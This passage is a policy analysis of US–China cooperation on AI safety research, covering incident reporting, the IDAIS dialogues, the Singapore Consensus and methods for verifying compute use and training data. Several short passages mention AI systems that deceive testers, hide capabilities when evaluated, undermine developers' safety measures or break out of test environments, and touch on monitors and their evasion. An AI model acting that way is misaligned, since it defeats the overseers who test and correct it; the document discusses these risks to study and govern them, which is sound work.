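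Contributions to a US–China cluster would probably be unequal. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The paper proposes that mid-sized powers pool resources to build their own frontier models and depend less on others. Countries that want to catch up have an obvious reason to share computers, but the United States would need a different one, such as better verification tools.

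The United States may be able to develop verification tools without China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to develop them. The consortium would set up hardware test sites for government, companies and nonprofits, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. This would provide the trial that Bucknall and colleagues want from a shared cluster, with much less risk of misuse by a rival, but it would do less to persuade Beijing that the tools can be trusted.

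### Protocols and incident reports

Protocols received the lowest risk ratings and have the most precedents. By early 2025 several Western companies had published safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a government-linked think tank. In 2024 the United States and China were among 30 countries that contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could also work on common standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft. That work would have to stay general, because detailed discussion could reveal weaknesses in existing defences.

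Agreeing on a protocol is more political than most research. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. According to the assessment, Chinese firms and officials have used this rule as a pretext for imposing standards that suited them, after Chinese participants had pushed those standards through an international body. The assessment treats such cases as exceptions, but the risk is greater if a government later makes an AI protocol compulsory.

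Incident reporting is the most practical candidate for cooperation. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. Researchers from the two countries could jointly work out what counts as an incident, which incidents to report, and who should receive what information. RAND, which prefers talks on this subject to technical cooperation, pointed out in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting and that American officials could learn from China's experience.

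Defining an incident is a research problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the European Union's definition of a serious incident, which covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment without doing damage might not qualify. Yet such near misses could be the most useful events to share, since they give a warning before anyone gets hurt. One model is aviation, where international rules cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame.

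Investigators also need records from before an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges the limits of reconstructing events afterwards. A joint project could therefore study what an AI agent should log as it works, and how much of that log a company could share without revealing its methods.

Few countries yet have stable incident-reporting arrangements that could be connected. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, assessed 24 countries and found that only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a similar gap. Of its 105 records on serious-incident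 reporting, 27 were for rules that require or recommend a report and 78 were for cases where no such rule existed.

Sharing incident reports may carry more risk than the ratings suggest. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to warn others. The warning contains no technical detail. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor takes the warning as a hint that the sender is ahead. The competitor's gain from speeding up its own research is:

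gain = v − c − h

Here v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the ordinary cost of rushing, and h is the extra risk that comes with a danger the competitor now knows to be real. The value v is higher if the sender is advanced (v_H) than if it is not (v_L). The competitor will speed up only if it puts the probability that the sender is advanced at or above:

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

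If c = 2, h = 1, v_L = 1 and v_H = 5, then u is 0.5. If advanced laboratories account for 60 per cent of dangerous findings, some warnings will cause the competitor to speed up even though it fully believes them. Advanced laboratories lose the most when it does, so they stay silent more often than others. Compulsory reporting would not solve this, because with these numbers the competitor would speed up after every report.

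A warning about software flaws can also show competitors what an AI model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. This alerted both the people who had to fix the software and Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The theoretical model has not been fitted to data.

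Ding concludes that a laboratory's voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if its only reward for giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt everyone. Payments for reporting are less reliable, because they can produce more warnings while making each one more likely to set off a race. Adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can make public warnings less provocative. For the United States and China, this means writing a common reporting form is as safe as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, but deciding who reads the completed forms is riskier.

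### Benefits and omissions

The paper compares risks without weighing benefits, as its authors acknowledge, and some of the riskiest subjects may be the most valuable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their models. Other developers are close to releasing similarly capable open-weight models. A government might decline a harmless project that nobody needs, but accept some leakage in return for a reliable test for biological misuse risk.

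*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) tries to quantify the benefit by modelling a verified pause in AI development. The model assumes that both countries pause work on capabilities and that the country behind does as much safety research as the leader. In one version, adding this research commitment to a 36-month pause lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. But the model also assumes that safety research does not affect how fast capabilities advance, so it leaves out the two capability risks that Bucknall and colleagues begin with. The estimate therefore holds only for research that avoids those risks.

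Countries might get much of the benefit of joint safety research without working together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that collaborative safety research might succeed even if other international initiatives fail, but that research by one country could also make everyone's practices safer. If a country can learn a method from a published paper, a joint program has to offer something more, such as trust in a verification tool or knowledge that only the partner has.

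Bucknall and colleagues also do not rate large parts of the field, including interpretability and alignment as a whole. Omitting interpretability matters because RAND reports that its findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who have trouble getting advanced chips. They briefly discuss systems that monitor and control AI models, and judge that evaluating these systems avoids the risks of evaluating the models directly. That seems optimistic, since a list of the attacks that got past a monitor would help an attacker.

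Scientists and policy researchers have since adopted the paper's approach, but not always its ranking of which research is easiest to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of potential mutual benefit, and the 2026 edition repeats the list. Both editions cite the Oxford-led paper in support, although it rated evaluation as harder to share. Bengio helped lead the 2026 edition and Bucknall contributed to it, so the endorsement is not independent. But that edition's steering committee also included senior Chinese scientists, so it provides some of the Chinese agreement that the Oxford-led paper lacks.

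Qiao and colleagues, a mostly Chinese team with a co-lead from Cambridge, ranked evaluation as the top priority for coordination, followed by verification and incident reporting. They were looking for weaknesses in how countries manage AI risks and paid less attention to what a rival might learn, so their ranking does not refute the Oxford-led one. It does suggest that a Chinese partner might want to start with evaluation, which Americans would find harder to share. The Institute for Progress's position is closer to that of Bucknall and colleagues. It recommends that the US government use its official AI dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures.

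The sharpest disagreement is over whether verification is worth the effort. An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, argues that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. Researchers can answer that chips can be counted and that some useful claims, such as which data a developer used, can be verified without limiting anything. But if the two governments will never agree to limits on AI, much of the proposed verification research would have no treaty to support, and its low risk would be a poor reason to fund it.

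## Scientists' calls for shared research priorities and funds

Many senior AI scientists in both countries want governments to pay for verification research before any treaty exists. They have argued for this at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in 2023 and produced a proposal for international research funds. Some of the same people later helped write the Singapore Consensus, a common research agenda that lists work such funds could support.

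### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio came from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang came from Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Three more dialogues followed, each ending in a joint statement. The numbers below come from the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

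| Dialogue | Signatories | From China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | A third of AI research budgets for safety; a global network of safety institutions |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | International funds for safety and verification research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Verifiable red lines; systems designed to be safe from the start |

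The American signatories are mostly professors and nonprofit staff, such as Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT. The Chinese signatories also include company executives. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun signed in Shanghai. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a leading American AI developer on any of the lists.

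The Chinese participants also have closer ties to their government. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, according to the organisers. Nobody signed as an American official, and the organisers describe no similar meeting with the American government.

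The Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues. It is a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, so it operates legally and financially under FAR.AI. Its partners have included the Ditchley Foundation, the Berggruen Institute (an American think tank) in Venice, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. The event pages list these partners but no donors, so it is unclear who pays for the meetings.

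### From a spending target to red lines

At Ditchley the signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. They also called on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The full text appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research papers at the time, by the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition. Paper counts don't measure spending, but the gap suggests that the scientists wanted a large change.

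The target would be hard to enforce, because the statement does not define safety research. A company could count all its spending on RLHF, which also makes models more useful, and get much closer to a third without changing its plans. A strict definition that excluded any work with commercial value would rule out some of the most effective safety techniques. Outsiders also cannot see how a company divides its research budget. A company that acted alone in moving money from capabilities to safety would risk falling behind competitors, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

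Even if everyone met the target, they would spend most of the money in their own countries, with American companies funding work in American laboratories and Chinese companies in Chinese ones. The Ditchley statement called for a global network of safety institutions and said that advances in safety should be shared widely, but it did not reserve any of the spending for joint work.

In Beijing the scientists proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Each ban raises a research problem, because regulators need a test to tell whether a system violates it. Deception is the hardest to test for, because a deceptive system might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

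The Shanghai dialogue concentrated on the problem of AI systems undermining their developers' safety measures. Its signatories pointed to growing evidence that some systems can do this and are inclined to. They wanted governments to require safety checks before and after a model's release, and they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines. They also asked for research on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards. The organisers planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026.

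### The proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds

The Venice dialogue produced the most developed proposal for funding joint research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states to treat safety as a field for academic and technical cooperation, separate from the wider competition over AI, and proposes a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds.

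The statement is inconsistent about who would pay. One passage calls for funding from a wide range of governments and philanthropists, so that the research stays independent. A later passage adds corporations to those who should make the research possible. One purpose of the funds is to check AI companies' claims about their own models, and a company that paid a large share might influence which claims researchers examined. But companies also control much of the money in AI, so the funds would have trouble reaching the intended size without them.

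That size differs between two published versions of the statement. In the text that IDAIS issued, as archived by Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a version with an eventual target of a third. If the world spent \$100 billion on AI research, a third would be about \$33 billion, while a donor might call \$1 billion significant. Companies would have spent the third proposed at Ditchley in their own laboratories, whereas the Venice funds would pay independent researchers, so the two targets together could come to two-thirds of all AI research spending.

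The funds would support basic safety research, but the signatories gave most attention to verification methods that protect private information. Governments would first use these methods at home, to check a developer's test results and confirm that promised safeguards were in place. Later they might use them to check each other's claims, such as a declaration about a large training run. The statement mentions independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. It also calls for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them, so that all sides can trust the results.

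Developing verification methods for domestic use first gives governments a reason to fund the research even if no treaty follows, because US and Chinese regulators could each use a reliable way to check companies' test results. This partly answers the objection that there is no treaty to verify. But it also weakens the case for joint research, since a country that only wants to check its own companies can build its own tools.

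Several people who signed the Venice statement, including Bengio and two Safe AI Forum staff members, also co-wrote the Oxford-led assessment that later rated verification as relatively safe to share. The two documents therefore support each other less than they would if they came from separate groups.

The statement leaves out most of what a treasury or foundation would need to know before paying:

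- how much each contributor would give, and for how long;
- which institution would hold the money and who would choose the projects;
- who would own the results, and whether some would stay secret;
- whether a researcher in one country could receive public money from the other, and under which laws.

The number of funds is unsettled. "A series" could mean several international funds that both countries pay into, or separate national funds with similar aims. Only a common fund, or separate funds with a common research plan and mixed teams, would produce a joint program.

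By December 2026 the proposal had not led to a funded US–China program. The dialogues also gave it less prominence after Venice. The Shanghai statement, issued ten months later, did not include the funds among its three main requests.

### How scientists wrote the Singapore Consensus

A fund would also need a list of research topics. In April 2025 Singapore's government invited more than 100 people from 11 countries to an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced such a list. In *The Singapore Consensus*, Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) describe how they wrote the list.

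A planning committee of eight prepared the first draft. Russell, Song and Tegmark came from American universities, while Ya-Qin Zhang and the governance scholar Xue Lan came from Tsinghua. Two members were from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and one was from a university in Singapore. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, and on existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British AI safety institute. Everyone at the meeting then received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to comments.

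American participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, RAND, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, among others. The Chinese side included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The list of contributors includes no employees of large Chinese AI companies and no one from the American AI safety institute, although the institute's British, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean counterparts all took part.

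The document was meant to include every participant's suggestions, which made agreement easier but made the result less useful for deciding what to fund. It covers most of technical AI safety and does not rank the topics, estimate their cost or assign them to anyone.

It divides the field into three areas. One is risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Researchers can do this with uplift studies, which compare people who use an AI system for a task, such as planning a cyberattack, to people who do the task without it. Another research goal is a secure testing environment that hides the model's parameters from the tester and the test from the developer.

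The second area, development, covers specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Tegmark and colleagues call this checking "verification", using the word in its engineering sense rather than to mean checking a rival's claims. Researchers can test a safety method by training a model with a known flaw, such as a hidden trigger that causes harmful behaviour, and seeing whether the method finds it.

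Most methods for checking on a rival fall under the third area, control, which covers monitoring AI systems and intervening once they are in use. This area includes chips that can report or restrict what runs on them, which the paper suggests could help verify international agreements. It also includes off-switches, records of what AI agents do, and using a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one.

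### What competitors could share

Tegmark and colleagues use "areas of mutual interest" to mean research results and information that developers would gain from sharing widely. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. They take general categories from the Oxford-led paper and add specific examples. Competitors could agree on the thresholds at which a risk requires action and warn each other when a new system proves useful to criminals anywhere in the world. They could also keep common records of serious incidents and compare which ways of managing risk have worked.

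But the passage that recommends such warnings also says that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A company can therefore tell a competitor what it found without explaining how. Even that may reveal something, since in Haotian Ding's model a warning can prompt a competitor to speed up.

None of the marked examples comes from the chapter on building AI systems, which contains most of the alignment and interpretability research. The paper states that not every case is marked, so the omission is not a judgement against sharing that work, though it is consistent with the concern about capability externalities.

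Most of the examples also involve exchanging information after each side has done its own research. Aviation mostly works this way too, since Boeing can learn from an Airbus accident without having Airbus engineers in its design office. The comparison therefore supports common standards and incident records better than it supports shared laboratories. It also assumes that accidents become known, which happens more easily with aircraft accidents than with failures inside a company's test environment.

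### The 2026 edition

Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, and Bengio and colleagues published a new edition of the Consensus that July, with contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations, up from two of eight the year before. Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Two CAICT staff members took part, but again nobody from CAISI did.

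The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions had grown despite efforts at prevention. This area includes repairing software faster after someone finds a flaw and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The edition also gives more weight to models that can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. If models did this in a US–China evaluation program, neither side could rely on the results.

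Bengio and colleagues also give more attention to open-weight models, and report estimates that these are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models. Because users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, Bengio and colleagues describe managing misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Their research priorities include testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that retraining does not restore it.

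A new section for policymakers sorts the most urgent topics under seven headings, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to mental health and loss of control. A funder could use this section more easily than the 2025 list. Under biological and chemical weapons, for example, it proposes uplift studies, agreed limits on acceptable risk, and common filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data. It still lacks a budget and a list of institutions that should do the work.

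The same edition also contains evidence that more research is sometimes the wrong remedy. Its authors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers lack incentives to use them. A joint research program would do little to change those incentives. The authors also consider the science on sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature, and write that progress now depends mainly on common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

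### Singapore as host

Singapore provided a meeting place, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, helped coordinate the writing in both years. Participants from the US and China can accept changes more easily because a text prepared this way belongs to neither government. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore government's page on the 2025 edition, says one aim was to "spur international research collaboration".

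Singapore, the host, has its own interests. IMDA officials argued in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that AI must be trustworthy before Southeast Asian countries will adopt it widely, and that research should take account of the region's needs. Singapore had already organised a challenge in which participants looked for flaws in how advanced models handle regional languages and values. China took part, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian countries. This is modest evidence that Singapore can organise practical testing with Chinese participants on a subject with little military value.

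In the autumn of 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told a forum on relations with China that countries could find common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting even if they regulated AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Two days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. He thought that it was too late to ask for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a trial of international AI incident reporting (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

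Of the three, the incident-reporting trial is closest to the work that the Consensus identifies as in competitors' common interest. It is small enough to begin without a treaty, but it would be of limited use to the two countries unless their companies took part.

Singapore may find it harder to stay acceptable to both sides. China has invited it to join a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads a separate AI coalition called Pax Silica. In September 2026, Singapore was still considering the Chinese invitation alongside its other international engagements, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). If Singapore joined the proposed organization, American officials might trust it less as a host.

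Besides hosting meetings, a third country could hold the money for a research fund, employ the staff who choose projects, and run the computers on which both sides test a verification tool. That would fill some of the gaps in the Venice proposal, which was signed by two Singaporeans, including the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. But a host cannot exempt visiting researchers from their own countries' laws on sharing technology.

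### What the signatures are worth

Scientists can easily sign a statement, and their signatures bind no government. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus took part as individuals, so OpenAI and Huawei have promised nothing. Meetings like these also attract people who already worry about AI risks and favour cooperation, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in either government. The Ditchley spending target has had little visible effect. The 2026 Consensus, whose committee included all four Ditchley conveners, reports that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace work on safety.

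Supporters can reply that a program needs agreed priorities before anyone can pay for it. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, and credits them with influencing several arms treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels is a senior adviser to the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign those treaties. Still, Pugwash suggests that unofficial talks can be useful years before governments are ready to act.

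The dialogues may also have had some influence in China. A participant quoted in FAR.AI's press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements in forming policy. The claim comes from inside the project, but the meetings with senior Chinese officials make it plausible. The dialogues have weaker ties to Washington, which would have to approve any official program and probably help pay for it.

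In the Consensus, Tegmark and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI within the next several years, but participants still agreed on how to study the question. The US and Chinese governments could also agree on how to study AI's dangers without first settling which are most serious.

The argument that priorities must come first was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Four statements and two editions of the Consensus have given scientists more than enough topics for a first program, and a longer list would not bring one much closer. In 1986, American environmentalists and Soviet scientists went further by setting up seismic stations themselves. A foundation might do something similar for AI by paying one American and one Chinese university to attack the same verification tool and publish what they find. This would cost a tiny fraction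 of the sums discussed in Venice, and its backers would have to answer the questions about ownership, secrecy and permission that the Venice statement left open.

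## Joint research on verifying claims about AI systems

Verification is the most common topic in proposals for US–China research, mainly because a verification tool is useless unless both countries trust it, which gives each a reason to help design it. Bucknall and colleagues expect this trust to depend on every layer of a verification system, from the chips to the inspection procedures. They add that joint development would help the system work with both countries' equipment.

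Governments also need verification tools before they can negotiate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from a deal but each fears that the other will cheat. It points out that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The Institute for Progress thinks that governments wanting a reliable AI agreement today would probably need blunt methods, such as mass inspections or shutting down data centres.

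Most of the research concerns computing power. A United Nations (2025) brief calls it one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. AI chips are also physical, so inspectors can count and guard them more easily than data or algorithms.

### Shavit's scheme of 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking whether anyone has broken agreed rules on large training runs. Later proposals reuse many of its parts.

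The system starts with a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would keep only a hash, a short string calculated from the copy, which would no longer match if anyone altered the copy later. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy.

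The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would check whether training from that transcript produces the parameters that were hashed. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

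Shavit offered the scheme as a set of problems for others to solve, some of them large. Firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs.

### What random inspections can catch

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose a developer spends 1 per cent of its chip-time on undeclared work and inspectors check 300 independent random samples. Each sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing the undeclared work, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

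1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

As long as 1 per cent of chip-time is undeclared, the size of the developer's stock doesn't affect the chance of detection. If the share is only 0.1 per cent, 300 samples give inspectors a 26 per cent chance of catching it, and they need about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

The example assumes that a check always recognises a violation when it lands on one. A more general formula is:

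chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × r)^n

Here q is the share of chip-time that breaks the rules, r is the chance that checking a sample of rule-breaking chip-time reveals the violation, and n is the number of samples checked. If r is only one half, checking 300 samples gives a 78 per cent chance of detecting a violation that takes up 1 per cent of chip-time.

Shavit worked through the example of a training run of about 10^25 operations, the projected size of a larger version of the language model Chinchilla. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 314 Nvidia H100 chips. If the developer owned 100,000 of them, q would be 0.314 per cent. A chip that records its memory every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a month, so r would be 95 per cent. About 770 inspections a year would then catch the run with 90 per cent probability. Shavit estimated that monitoring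 a world stock of 10 million chips, each more powerful than an H100, would require checking 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These figures hold only if the samples are random and independent. A developer who learns in advance which chips inspectors will choose can move the work to other chips. If all 300 samples come from one building, inspectors learn little about the other buildings.

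False alarms are also a problem. If each check wrongly flags honest work 1 per cent of the time, an honest developer has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The two governments would have to measure the error rate together and agree on what happens after an alarm. Otherwise, they could repeat the long dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, by which a rational government cheats only if:

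chance of detection × penalty < chance of escape × gain

With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the gain from cheating would have to be more than 19 times the penalty to justify the risk, compared with about 3.5 times at 78 per cent. A government that believed advanced AI would give it a decisive military lead might take the risk at either rate, so the paper treats the choice of a target detection rate as largely political.

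### Hidden data centres

Sampling cannot detect chips in places inspectors never look. A government could declare every chip in its known data centres, train a forbidden model in a secret one and still pass all 300 checks.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding unknown sites the part of verification most likely to fail. The eight proposals they compared focus more on monitoring known ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable, but around a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

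Large data centres are hard to hide. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government conceals its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

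A violator can divide the work among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute* considers networks of hidden clusters with 16 to 2,048 chips each, placed inside factories and other industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. Smaller clusters are harder to notice, but the same amount of computing requires more of them, so random inspections are more likely to find one.

The difficulty of verification also depends on what an agreement restricts. Among the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, some would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations, while another would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of policing the training limit, but to police the cluster limit they would have to find equipment the size of a cupboard.

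Finding hidden sites is also a poor subject for joint research, because a country that explains how it would find a rival's secret data centre teaches the rival how to hide one. The Institute for Progress would leave this job to American intelligence agencies working alone. Joint research is better suited to checking what happens inside declared sites.

### Confirming how much computing a training run used

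At a declared site, inspectors want to know how much computing the developer did and for what purpose. The developer might claim that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, or that a data centre only runs finished models (inference).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a method for checking a developer's account of its computing. Sensors record physical signals such as power use, and analysts use these to estimate how much computing took place. The developer declares every job, and trusted computers rerun some of them to check the declarations. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of the estimated computing, the developer has to explain the rest.

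Inspectors would learn the total and the pattern of power use. The model, data and code would stay secret, provided the reruns were done on machines that inspectors could not read. The estimate of the total is the weak point. According to Baker and colleagues, predicting how efficiently a given cluster could do a given job, and how much power it would draw, is an unsolved problem. A developer with more efficient software than inspectors assumed could do the declared work with less power and use the rest for undeclared work.

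Power readings can also show what kind of work chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use peaks together, while inference tends to draw power more evenly. The Institute for Progress thinks it may be trivial to tell the two apart when nobody is disguising the work, but considers it an open question whether the method would still work against deliberate disguise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) partly answers this question by showing that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in declared inference, as long as the chips train in step. A developer might still evade the meter by training in a less synchronised way, though this would probably be less efficient.

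Metering seems to be the technical method closest to practical use between rivals, because it requires no access to anyone's chip design or code.

### Confirming which data a model was trained on

A developer might want to prove that it trained a model on a stated dataset, or that it left out something dangerous, such as research on making viruses more infectious. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that removing a very small part of the training data can weaken a model in one hazardous field without making it worse at anything else. Competing companies could agree to remove such data if each could confirm that the others had done so.

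Most of the proposed methods build on Shavit's training transcript, a record of the data, settings and saved versions of a model. Training again with the same data and settings in the same order produces almost exactly the same parameters, so a developer would have trouble inventing a false history that leads to the right model. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would rerun only short stretches between saved versions. They would see only whether each stretch matched, and the data would stay secret.

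Much of the difficulty comes from small differences in how chips carry out calculations, which prevent a rerun from matching the original exactly even when the developer is honest. The test must therefore allow some error, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide cheating within it. A developer might also prepare data to pass a partial rerun, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such data among the problems still to solve. Proving that something was absent from the training data is harder still, because the developer has to account for all the data and not just a sample.

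Research on proving what data went into a model is preliminary, according to the Institute for Progress, but it is well suited to universities in two countries because they can train small models on public data, try to fake each other's training transcripts, and publish the results without revealing secrets.

### Auditing a model without seeing its parameters

Suppose China wants to know whether an American model can help someone design a weapon. The American company will not share the model's parameters, and China will not reveal its test questions because the company could train the model to pass. A private audit would have to keep both the parameters and the questions secret.

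One purely mathematical approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else about the model. The calculations are still far too slow for the largest systems, though they are getting faster. The Institute for Progress cites an industry-funded competition that awarded more than \$4 million for speeding up such proofs. Average speedups ranged from about 2 to 11 times, and one category improved 150-fold.

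Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, maintain and guard together. The audit would work as follows:

1. As the company's own machines run, they produce hashes of the model, code and data.
2. The company sends the encrypted model to the neutral centre, where the hash shows that it is the same model.
3. The other country sends its secret test in the same way.
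4. The centre runs the test, and both sides see only the result.

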